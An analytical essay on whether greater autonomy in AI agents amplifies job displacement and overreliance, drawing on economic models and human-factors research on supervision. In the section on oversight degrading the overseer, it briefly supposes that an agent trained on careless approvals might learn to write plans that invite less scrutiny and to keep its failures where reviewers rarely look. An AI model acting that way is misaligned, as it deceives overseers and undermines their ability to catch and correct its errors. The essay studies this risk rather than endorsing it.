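# Whether greater autonomy in AI systems amplifies job displacement and overreliance

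## What autonomy is and what it would mean for it to amplify a harm

An AI agent is an artificial-intelligence system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages, over several steps. A chatbot only returns an answer, while an agent built on the same language model (the trained program that produces the text) can look up a customer's order, check it against the returns policy, write to the customer and issue a refund. Companies began to market agents heavily at the end of 2024, and people have since raised two worries about them that predate agents. One is displacement, the loss of work because a system takes over people's tasks. The other is overreliance, in which people accept what a system does when they ought to have checked it. Agents add autonomy, the freedom to act without a person's direction or approval. It is an open question whether that freedom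 makes either harm larger than the systems' abilities alone would.

Researchers have no standard definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. Both definitions include independence, which makes it awkward to ask what happens when an agent has more or less of it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models, instead defines agents by their tools, so autonomy can vary from one agent to the next.

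### Autonomy and capability

Capability is what a system can do when allowed to try. Autonomy is how far it acts without human direction or approval in a given deployment. Suppose a shop's agent reads a complaint about a broken kettle, finds the order and works out that the shop owes the customer $40. If the shop requires approval, the agent drafts the refund and a clerk must approve it before the shop pays. Otherwise, the agent issues the refund itself. The model, the tools and the chance of a mistake are the same in both cases, so the agent's capability is the same and only its autonomy differs.

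The switch is real, and small. In OpenAI's developer documentation, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a customer-support agent has a tool for cancelling orders, and one setting on that tool makes the run pause until someone approves or rejects the cancellation. (The documentation allows "a person or policy" to do the approving, so an approval step does not by itself prove that a human is involved.)

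Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) generalise the point in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, arguing that developers can choose an agent's autonomy without changing its capabilities or surroundings. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of things an agent can act on. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day with nobody watching, while an agent with dozens of tools may stop for feedback at every step.

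Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil turned the same distinction into a review procedure in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They compare the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but must still ask first. Reviewers rate what the agent can do, then choose a permitted level no higher than that rating by asking how much damage an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it and who would answer for it. A weaker system with a narrow enough job may get more freedom than a stronger one.

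Some papers instead define autonomy as a capacity. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) defines it as the capacity to perceive, plan and learn without outside control, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines it as the capacity to act without external direction. Capacity is relevant, since nobody can usefully leave alone a system that cannot plan. But the kettle agent has the same capacity whether the approval step is on or off, so this definition does not distinguish the two cases. Anthropic describes autonomy as a feature of a deployment, shaped jointly by the model's behaviour, the product's design and the user's habits. That definition is more useful here because a user who turns off approvals increases the system's autonomy even though the developer has changed nothing.

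### Five roles for the user

Scales of automation are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work, through the car industry's levels for self-driving, to Feng and colleagues' five levels, each named for the role left to the user. Feng and colleagues run one request through all five levels, with the same model, tools and computer each time. The user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

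As an *operator*, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request, and completes lines of code once the user has opened a dataset. As a *collaborator*, the user edits the agent's draft plan and shares the work with it. The agent reads and summarises reports, while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis and can take over the agent's share at any moment.

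The agent takes the lead when the user becomes a *consultant*. It plans and carries out the research, asking the user along the way which literature deserves a closer look and whether its references seem reliable. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take the work over. An *approver* has less to do. The agent displays its plan for information only, chooses its own datasets, and turns to the user when it meets a login screen, needs a password for an analysis tool, or needs the format of the final report confirmed. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch while the agent works, and then receives a finished report with code and charts.

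Two older terms classify these roles differently. A *human in the loop* must approve or decide before an action takes effect, like the clerk who clicks to approve the kettle refund. A *human on the loop* watches while the system acts and can intervene, like a supervisor who follows the day's refunds on a screen and can stop them. Feng and colleagues' observer is on the loop only in a limited sense, because the observer can intervene only by shutting everything down.

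All of these terms describe what a design permits a person to do, not what the person actually does. A clerk who approves 400 refunds a day without opening any of them still counts as "in the loop" and as an "approver". Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" among the problems designers have yet to solve.

### The two harms

Displacement is the loss of work, or of openings for new workers, because a system takes over tasks. A firm that stops advertising junior posts because a system does the work has displaced people, even if it dismisses no one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel name analyzing legal documents and writing software as work that agents could take over.

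Displacement is easy to confuse with exposure and with automating use. Economists estimate an occupation's *exposure*, meaning how many of its tasks AI can do or is being used for. A bookkeeper whose letters an AI could draft counts as exposed even if nobody loses work and a person still signs the letters. Researchers also distinguish *automating use*, in which AI does a task in place of a person, from *complementing use*, in which it helps a person do it. Automating use does not require much autonomy, because someone can have a chatbot write a whole letter and still read every line before sending it.

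Overreliance is accepting a system's output or action when it is wrong and checking would have been worth the effort. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour, which separates it from trust. A programmer may distrust a model and still paste in its insecure code because the deadline is tonight. The paper's definition also includes handing over a decision one should have kept, and this part matters more as autonomy increases. A clerk who must approve an agent's refunds over-relies by approving a bad one, but when the approval step is off, the overreliance lies in the choice to leave the agent alone.

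The clause about effort separates overreliance from justified reliance. A check is worth making when the chance of an error, times the chance that the check would catch it, times the loss it would prevent, exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose one refund in a hundred is wrong, a clerk who checks always catches the error, and checking costs 50 cents of the clerk's time. Checking a $20 refund saves 20 cents on average, which is less than the check costs. Checking a $2,000 refund saves $20. Skipping the check is therefore overreliance for the $2,000 refund but justified for the $20 one, even if the $20 refund turns out to be wrong.

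Laboratory researchers usually define overreliance without considering the effort of checking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Accepting any wrong advice is therefore overreliance, and rejecting any right advice is underreliance. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system gets good results but is complying rather than relying on it appropriately. This stricter definition suits experiments, where each answer takes little effort to weigh. It fits less well with highly autonomous agents, which tend to take thousands of small, mostly correct actions.

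People can also lose out by relying on AI too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help. Wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, while they missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from the AI's help. When two AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the rate at which teams were misled rose above 10%.

### A test for amplification

Autonomy amplifies a harm if the harm is larger with a more autonomous AI system than with a less autonomous one of equal capability.

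An invented example shows what the condition excludes. A shop handles 1,000 refunds a day, and clerks working by hand spend six minutes on each, or 100 hours in total. If an agent drafts the refunds and clerks take a minute to approve each one, the work falls to about 17 hours. If the agent issues the refunds itself and clerks see only the unusual cases, it falls to perhaps 2. Under the test, autonomy accounts for only 15 of the 98 hours removed. The other 83 were removed when the agent became able to draft refunds well, while a human still approved every one, so comparing only the first and last arrangements would overstate the effect of autonomy.

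In the same shop, the effect of autonomy on errors depends on how many the clerks catch. If the agent gets 20 refunds wrong each day and the clerks catch 12, switching off approval raises the uncaught errors from 8 to 20. If the clerks catch none, switching it off changes nothing. Switching it off could even reduce errors, since Feng and colleagues say that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, the user's interventions may introduce mistakes that the agent would have avoided.

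The best-known claim that risk grows with autonomy does not quite meet the test. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against building agents with no human control because more risks arise as users give up more control. They include job loss and over-reliance among those risks. But their levels of autonomy range from a model that has no effect on how a program runs to one that writes and executes its own code. Each step up adds new capabilities as well as removing human control, so a rise in risk between levels cannot be attributed to autonomy alone. Their evidence consists of product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and earlier literature, which make the claim plausible but do not measure the effect.

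### Why real data mix the two

Outside a laboratory, capability and autonomy tend to rise together, because people give more autonomy to agents that perform well. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* advises companies to have people oversee sensitive actions, such as large refunds, until they are more confident that the agent is reliable. A company that follows this advice stops requiring approval at about the time its agent becomes good, so a comparison across companies will find the better agents where autonomy is highest. Because better agents make fewer errors, the comparison makes autonomy look safer than it is. It probably also makes autonomy look more harmful to jobs than it is, since a better agent would have taken over more work even under supervision.

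The longest uninterrupted runs of Anthropic's coding agent have grown longer, but the company warns that running time is an imperfect measure of autonomy. Runs get shorter when more capable models finish the same job sooner, and longer when users attempt more ambitious jobs. An influx of new users also changes the average, even if nobody's habits change. Anthropic also can't see all human oversight, because an agent that looks independent in the company's records may have a human reviewer later in the process, inside a customer's own software.

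Standard tests do not help much in measuring autonomy, because they score how often an agent completes a task. Feng and colleagues propose instead to find the least user involvement with which an agent can pass a given threshold. This is an improvement, but it seems to measure how much help an agent needs rather than how much freedom it has. An agent that needs no help may still work under an employer who must approve every action. The cleanest comparison is between the same model under different permissions. Firms could provide this comparison when they allow a capable agent less autonomy than it can handle, as Zheng and colleagues describe for a data-engineering agent, and later relax the rule without upgrading the model.

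### What "unchecked" adds

Autonomy is *unchecked* when it lacks effective oversight, meaning supervision that detects when closer checking is needed and stops or corrects errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, insist that having an overseer does not guarantee effective oversight, and they use several terms for the ways it fails. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. *Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention caused by having to approve many actions. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a system does the work; a deskilled overseer may examine an error closely and still not recognise it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than people can review, and notes that it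 can set in long before any visible failure.

The approval setting therefore does not determine how well an agent is checked. If a clerk approves a refund agent's payments without reading them, the agent is in practice unchecked. With approval switched off, the same agent may be decently supervised if someone examines a random sample every evening and can halt the payments and recover the money. Anthropic likewise holds that overseers need to be able to intervene when it matters but need not approve every action. The company sells agents and stands to gain from light approval rules, but that does not affect whether the argument is sound. The effect on displacement is different because real supervision takes hours of somebody's working day, so the deployment that guards best against overreliance may also be the one that keeps more people employed.

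Evidence on these questions can establish four things: *cause*, that autonomy, rather than something that changed alongside it, produced the harm; *scale*, how much harm there is across a workforce or an economy; *direction*, whether the harm rises or falls as autonomy rises; and *possibility*, that the harm can happen at all.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
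| Theory | Possibility, and direction if its assumptions hold | Whether the assumptions hold, and scale |
| Controlled experiments that vary autonomy and keep the model fixed | Cause | Scale, since the tasks are short and the setting is artificial |
| Observations of deployed systems | Direction | Cause, since models, tasks and users change together |
| Payroll and hiring records | Scale of job changes | Cause, since the records rarely show how much autonomy an employer's AI had |
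| Case reports | Possibility | How common such cases are |
| Surveys and forecasts | The direction that people perceive or expect | Whether they are right |

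## Economic theory of when unsupervised systems replace workers

Most economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask which of them a machine will take over. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, set out the standard version of this model. Firms give each task to people or to machines, whichever does it more cheaply, and new technology changes which tasks go to machines. An insurer that buys software to read claims has less work for its claims readers, which is the *displacement effect*. The *productivity effect* is that handling a claim becomes cheaper, so the insurer can cut its prices, sell more policies and hire people for the tasks the software can't do. The software may also create new work, such as investigating the claims it flags as suspicious. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the *reinstatement effect* because it puts people back into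 production.

The gains in the model do not necessarily offset the losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* that automation raises output per worker more than it raises wages, so labour's share of national income falls. They consider new tasks a stronger counterweight than higher productivity.

The productivity effect depends on how much the machine saves. If a clerk handles a claim for $30 and software does it for $29, the clerk loses the work and the price of insurance hardly changes. Software that did it for $3 would displace the same clerk but could make insurance much cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term *so-so automation* for technology that is good enough to replace people but saves little. It can therefore be worse for workers than much better technology.

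### Human review as a task

When an AI agent decides a claim and a person checks the decision, the checking is itself a paid task. Greater autonomy removes some or all of it.

Removing human review can also be so-so automation. Suppose review costs an insurer $8 a claim and prevents errors that would cost the insurer an average of $7.50 a claim. Dropping review saves 50 cents a claim and eliminates the reviewer's job. If customers bear most of the cost of errors, the insurer may drop review even when the errors cost more in total than the review did.

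*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) formally models how firms choose how often a person checks the AI's work. In the model, production is a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand or verify an AI's output for it, or the AI can do several steps in a row while a person verifies only the last output. In one of the paper's examples, an AI fetches a data scientist's data, runs the analysis and drafts the report, and the data scientist checks only the report. A longer chain fails more often, but each attempt needs only one check. If that check takes t minutes and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expected human time is t/(q₁q₂q₃), because the person sends failed attempts back until one succeeds.

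Their numerical example can be used to test whether autonomy amplifies displacement. Three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 minutes by hand, or 39 in total. The AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking a single attempt takes 25, 3.5 and 4 minutes. If a person must verify every step the AI does, only the last step is worth handing over, and expected human time falls to 35.4 minutes. If the same AI may run all three steps with one check at the end, expected human time falls to 15.6 minutes. Of the 23.4 minutes saved, 3.6 come from what the AI can do under full review, and 19.8 come from letting it work unchecked between steps. In the refund shop, by contrast, most of the saving came before anyone switched off approval, because checking a refund is quick, whereas checking the first step here takes as long as doing it.

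The model counts labour but omits undetected errors. It assumes that the reviewer always recognises a failed chain from the final output, but in practice a wrong database query can produce a plausible report. Its prediction that AI use will cluster in neighbouring steps has some support. Demirer and colleagues found such clusters in documented business processes and in American occupations, though they relied on a language model to order the tasks within each occupation.

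### Demand and the cost of AI

Less labour per claim or per report does not have to mean fewer jobs, because a cheaper service attracts more customers. Suppose a person takes 60 minutes to process a file, and an agent can process it if a person then reviews the result for r minutes. Labour per file falls to r/60 of its old level. Suppose also that the price falls in the same proportion. The elasticity of demand, ε, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The number of files then changes by the factor (r/60)^(−ε). Employment is labour per file times the number of files, so it changes by the factor

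(r/60)^(1−ε).

With 20 minutes of review and a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, employment falls to about 0.58 of its old level. If the firm gives the same agent's work only two minutes of review, employment falls to 0.18. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment rises to about 1.7 times its old level with 20 minutes of review and 5.5 times with two. Cutting review from 20 minutes to two changes only the agent's autonomy, and it increases the job loss where demand responds weakly to price and the job gain where demand responds strongly.

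That result depends on the generous assumptions that the AI is free, labour is the only cost, competition forces firms to pass every saving on to customers, and no new bottleneck (such as a shortage of judges to hear the extra cases) limits how many files anyone can use.

The assumption that AI is free matters most when review is short. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with people on the same tasks. People charged an average of $24.79 a task, while an open-source agent cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. The models were early ones, and the agent's cost excludes any human checking. The higher figure is about a tenth of the human price, or roughly six minutes' wages on a 60-minute file. If the price includes both this cost and r minutes of review, it falls to (r + 6)/60 of its old level, and employment changes by the factor (r/60) × ((r + 6)/60)^(−ε). The table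 gives employment relative to a level of 1 before the agent was introduced.

| Review per file | ε = 0.5, free AI | ε = 0.5, AI costs 6 minutes' wages | ε = 1.5, free AI | ε = 1.5, AI costs 6 minutes' wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.58 | 0.51 | 1.73 | 1.17 |
| 12 minutes | 0.45 | 0.37 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| 2 minutes | 0.18 | 0.09 | 5.48 | 0.68 |

With a demand elasticity of 1.5, a modest charge for the AI turns the large job gain at two minutes of review into a loss. Employment peaks at 12 minutes of review, and below about four minutes it is lower than before the agent was introduced. The price can't fall below the cost of running the agent, so once labour is a small part of the price, cutting review time further attracts few new customers but still reduces reviewers' hours. With no review, employment in this task is zero however strong demand is, so strong demand protects jobs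 much better when the agent is supervised.

### How much review firms will buy

So far r has been taken as given, but firms choose it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a reason for them to keep people involved. AI performance gets sharply more expensive to improve as it rises, so a firm may do best to let the AI handle what it does cheaply and pay people to resolve the rest. Partial automation can then last even when full automation is possible.

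Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the opposite pressure to be stronger. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on human time and experience. This leaves a growing set of tasks that agents can do for almost nothing but nobody can afford to check. A firm that deploys agents for these tasks keeps the savings while others bear much of the risk, so skipping verification can be rational for the firm but harmful overall. The argument depends on humans continuing to do the checking, but in some fields software can do it, by testing a program or checking a formally written proof. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because both systems may share the same blind spots. This objection is strong when one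 language model grades another, but weaker for mechanical tests.

Even a firm that wants careful review may find it hard to pay for. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a setting in which a final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses the error. Suppose the employer pays the reviewer a bonus for each correct file, and checking a file takes 50 cents' worth of effort and always catches a mistake. If the AI gets one file in ten wrong, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $5 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI gets one in a thousand wrong, the bonus must be at least $500, and the employer will pay it on nearly every file whether or not anyone checked. The required payment grows without limit as the AI's accuracy approaches perfection. This result applies only when pay depends on observed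 accuracy alone, and the paper also studies payment schemes meant to avoid the problem.

### Advisers and co-workers

Lower labour demand can appear as lower wages or worse roles instead of unemployment. Ide and Talamàs (2023) modelled this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* by holding an AI's knowledge fixed and varying only what it may do. In their model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and take the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable colleagues. An autonomous AI can do the routine work or give advice, while a non-autonomous AI can only advise.

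Total output is higher with an autonomous AI than with one that only advises, because a firm can use the autonomous AI for production as well as for advice. But the least knowledgeable people earn more with the advisory AI, which helps them with hard problems and doesn't compete with them for work. The most knowledgeable people earn more with the autonomous AI, which does routine work for them and leaves them the harder problems. People whose knowledge matches the autonomous AI's are always worse off when it arrives, because firms can rent a perfect substitute for them.

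Because the AI's knowledge is the same in both versions, the comparison comes about as close to isolating autonomy as theory does. However, everyone in the model finds work of some kind, so autonomy changes who gains but cannot cause unemployment. An AI that may only advise is also more restricted than an agent that does the job and waits for approval, so the model doesn't show how an approval step alone would affect wages.

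### Speed of adjustment

An employer can remove an approval step in an afternoon, but a claims handler may need years to learn another trade. Acemoglu and Restrepo list this skill mismatch among the frictions that slow the economy's adjustment, and warn that firms may automate too quickly. Some models omit this friction. For example, *GATE* (2025), a model of economy-wide AI automation, by default lets people move seamlessly from automated tasks to the remaining ones.

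Job losses may come suddenly even if AI improves gradually. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, small improvements often leave the cheapest way to arrange work unchanged. When reliability passes a threshold, it becomes worthwhile to have AI do longer chains of steps, and the firm reorganises several steps at once. A recession could cause many firms to reorganise at the same time, since firms short of money have more reason to make cuts they had postponed. The people they dismiss would then look for work when few other firms are hiring.

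Because displaced workers are also customers, competing firms can automate more than is good even for their owners, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) show in *The AI Layoff Trap*. For example, suppose an AI does the work of a $100 worker for $30. At the paper's illustrative rates, the displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. A firm with nine equal rivals bears only $3.50 of that loss but keeps the whole $70 saving. With very many competitors, firms in this example automate at twice the rate that would maximise their joint profits. The problem is worse when workers take longer to find new jobs, because they recover less of their income.

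The baseline model is deliberately simple, with fixed wages and owners who spend none of their profits in the industry. Relaxing those assumptions weakens the effect but does not remove it. In the model, each automated task also displaces one whole worker, as when an AI agent works without a human reviewer. If part of the AI's $30 cost were a reviewer's wage, the firm would still save $70, but workers would lose less income and the industry would lose fewer sales.

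### Why junior posts may go first

Firms can leave a vacancy unfilled more easily than they can dismiss someone, and beginners often do the tasks that are easiest to automate. The way firms divide work may expose beginners further. Gans (2026) shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that a senior job can survive because it combines several tasks, while the firm eliminates the less expert role that used to include the automated task.

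Requiring a person to approve an AI agent's work probably does little to protect beginners' jobs. A senior lawyer who used to correct a trainee's draft can correct an agent's draft instead, so the trainee may lose the work even while a person still checks all of the agent's output. Greater autonomy could then reduce the hours the senior lawyer spends reviewing. If so, the early loss of junior jobs is due more to AI's capability than to its autonomy, which would matter more for any later losses among experienced staff.

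Autonomy might help some beginners. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices who pay for their training by working for experts at low wages. Automation makes that labour less valuable, and because wages can't fall below zero, the best experts take on fewer novices. But if automation also cuts the time an expert spends supervising each project, the expert can run more projects and may need more novices overall. Ide judges that early evidence on generative AI fits a loss of training places better than an expansion. Fewer training places would also mean fewer experienced people to supervise AI agents later.

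### New tasks, bottlenecks and agents that can do both

Optimists reply that automating most of a job makes the rest of it more valuable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in May 2026 that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10%, which will grow to fill their day. In the formula above, if AI is free, this requires an elasticity of demand of at least 1. At 0.5, only about a third of the jobs survive. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* likewise treats demand as one factor in whether the job improves or shrinks.

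The remaining work can also gain value because the benefit of doing one task well depends on how well the others are done. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb multiply the qualities of all the tasks, so a failure in one spoils the whole product. Suppose a person does the last of five tasks and can raise its quality from 0.9 to 1 by taking extra care. If the other four each have a quality of 0.9, the extra care adds 0.066 to the quality of the final product. If machines raise those four to 0.99, it adds 0.096, nearly 50% more. The person also has more time to take that care. Gans cautions that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible.

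Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, uses a similar bottleneck to explain why AI had not noticeably raised American unemployment by mid-2026. He points out that no occupation in the US Labor Department's database has all its tasks handled by Claude, and that complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its errors (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). Lichtenberg objects that rising demand takes time to create jobs, while Amodei expects AI to spread faster than earlier technologies.

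All of these replies require some valuable task that agents can't do, or can't do cheaply. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines what happens without such a task. It assumes that AI can do every kind of economically valuable work without human guidance, and that computing power grows without limit. An essential task that only people did would hold back growth and become ever more valuable, until it was worth spending computing power on it. Computers therefore eventually take on all the essential tasks, although people may still work alongside them or keep less essential jobs. A worker's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. If an hour of accountancy takes $50 of computing, for example, an accountant earns at most $50 an hour. Average wages end up higher than before such AI existed, but labour's share of national income tends towards zero. New tasks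 don't change this, because agents can do those too.

This result applies to the long run and leaves out how people fare before then. It also depends on unlimited computing power. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if computing power is limited and some essential physical task needs more than is available, people keep doing that task.

Many writers expect people to take up the new task of supervising AI. The Carnegie Endowment's map of the jobs debate includes this as one outcome, and Catalini and colleagues expect people to earn their living partly by verifying agents' work and accepting liability for it. But greater autonomy removes this task. Supervision can still provide jobs if customers, insurers or the law require it, or if people remain better at it than machines. The number of jobs also depends on how long each check takes. If reviewers spend two minutes on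 a file that once took an hour, a firm needs thirty times as many files to occupy the same number of people.

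## Why human supervision may weaken as systems do more

Jobs supervising AI agents are worth having only if people can do them well, and psychologists had doubts about people's ability to supervise automation long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the work of operators in automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks that are too hard to automate. In practice, operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

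Both duties get harder as the automation improves. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. An operator who has only watched the process for a long time slips back towards the beginner's level, but must take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

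Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which little happened. An alarm can signal problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators must also judge whether the computer's decisions are right, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task" because the company installed the computer to make better decisions than they can.

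An operator may have minutes or seconds to stabilise a plant, but an office clerk can often leave a refund until the morning. The half-hour limit was also found for people watching displays, not reading documents. Her argument therefore applies best to agents that act quickly and irreversibly, for example by deleting files, and to the loss of skill, which happens however fast the agent acts.

### How attention fails

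Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A clerk makes an error of commission by approving a refund on the agent's recommendation, even though the purchase date on the same screen shows that the claim is too late. The clerk makes an error of omission by relying on the agent's flags and missing a customer who has claimed twice, because the agent did not flag it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found automation bias in novices and experts and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

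*Complacency* is the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it has worked well so far. According to the same review, it arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and simple practice does not cure it. It is often sensible to pay less attention to something that has worked 500 times in a row. If a $2,000 refund has a 1% chance of being wrong, it is worth spending up to $20 to check it, but if the chance is 0.1%, it is worth spending only $2. Complacency becomes overreliance when attention falls further than the risk does. Because complacency is a response to reliability, a more reliable agent can cause it even if a clerk still approves every refund.

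The loss of *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is going on, depends more directly on autonomy. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. A programmer who works alongside an agent builds up a similar picture along the way, but one who returns after two hours to find the agent asking permission to delete a database table has to reconstruct that picture or guess. Slides published by NASA describe a general trade-off in which a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. The slides express optimism that a more transparent system can reduce the problems.

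Too little autonomy can cause approval fatigue, in which people interrupted by too many requests check them less carefully. Hyrax, a software website, reports a test by Anthropic in which people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tired users may also avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to do this with its coding agent. Users can confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage, or they can switch off every permission request. Switching off the requests is unsafe, but it is tempting because a sandbox takes work to maintain. An agent that asked only about the few actions that could do serious damage would have more autonomy and would probably be better supervised.

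### Lost skill and unreadable volume

Deskilling may also weaken supervision, though more slowly. Bainbridge argues that people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that classroom teaching cannot replace learning by doing the task and seeing the results. Deskilling does not require much autonomy. A lawyer who spends five years correcting and approving every draft an agent produces still writes few of her own. Mitchell and colleagues add that experts are especially likely to over-rely on AI just outside their field, as when an experienced developer has an agent write code in an unfamiliar programming language.

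Agents can also produce more than anyone can read. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check one. Even an alert reviewer can check only 120 actions an hour, and so will catch at most about 20% of the errors unless something indicates which actions to check. With five such agents, the limit falls to about 4%.

People cope by reading something shorter than the full record of an agent's work, such as its plan or test results. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Bainbridge proposed instead that the computer make decisions using methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even when this is technically inefficient. For an agent, this would mean giving up some of the time that autonomy was supposed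 to save.

### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues combine these mechanisms to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Nobody can test in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so people have to catch some errors while it works. Catching them takes attention, situation awareness and expertise, and prolonged work with agents weakens all three.

The slogan somewhat overstates the evidence. Many of the studies behind it are of people who used AI to write or think, or who monitored older kinds of machines. One measured brain connectivity in people writing essays, which is very different from measuring their ability to spot a bad database command. The argument is strongest for passive supervision. Supervision that includes real work, such as redoing a sample of cases by hand, might even preserve skill. The argument also does not separate the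 effects of autonomy from those of capability.

The most original part of the paper concerns training. Developers often judge a deployed agent by how many tasks it completes and how often users approve its work, and they may use the same signals to train the next version. Suppose an alert reviewer approves 95% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. Those approvals are good evidence of quality. If a tired reviewer approves 97% of both, the approvals provide no evidence of quality, and the few rejections may depend on how confident a plan sounds or how easy it is to skim. Even if nobody intended it, an agent trained on such approvals would learn to write smooth, simplified plans, which would invite less scrutiny and make the next round of approvals worse evidence. An agent that could predict which parts of its work a reviewer was unlikely to inspect might also learn to keep its failures there.

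Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not demonstrate it in any product. How serious it is depends on how much weight developers give ordinary users' approvals and whether they compare those approvals with independent checks of the work.

They also answer three objections, including that the effects are exaggerated and people will adapt as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the reader to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference from search engines is real, and the older finding that practice does not eliminate complacency supports their reply. But their evidence on the size of the effects consists largely of self-reports and the essay study, so the effects could still be modest.

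Another objection is that better tools, such as explanations and activity logs, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools help, but an explanation is useful only to someone with the attention and knowledge to assess it, and it can itself be wrong or create unjustified trust. No interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or unqualified. Bainbridge similarly worried that operators might learn little from a display so clear that they could take it in without thinking. These points answer the objection well for explanations, but they are much less effective against tools that do not depend on the reviewer's attention, such as software that compares each refund with the sales record, or a delay during which the shop can cancel a payment. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend some automatic checks.

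The last objection is that progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, that a system serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them, and that training on people's preferences passes on the carelessness of the people who supply them. This reply is convincing for current agents. However, they also observe that developers are replacing human ratings with AI ratings, which they see as a further loss of human correction. This change also weakens the feedback loop they describe, because tired users' approvals have less influence on training. A milder form of the objection is plainly right, since agents that make fewer errors need less checking, but whether they do less harm depends on how much the checking is reduced.

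### When a better system does more harm

The number of errors that get past a supervisor is

missed errors = actions × error rate × (1 − detection rate),

where the detection rate is the share of errors that somebody catches in time. The table applies the formula to an invented agent and its possible successors.

| Arrangement | Actions | Error rate | Detection rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
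| Original agent, careful checking | 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| Better agent, careless checking | 1,000 | 2% | 30% | 14 |
| Better agent, moderate checking | 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| Better agent, careful checking | 1,000 | 2% | 90% | 2 |
| Better agent, careful checking, more work | 5,000 | 2% | 90% | 10 |
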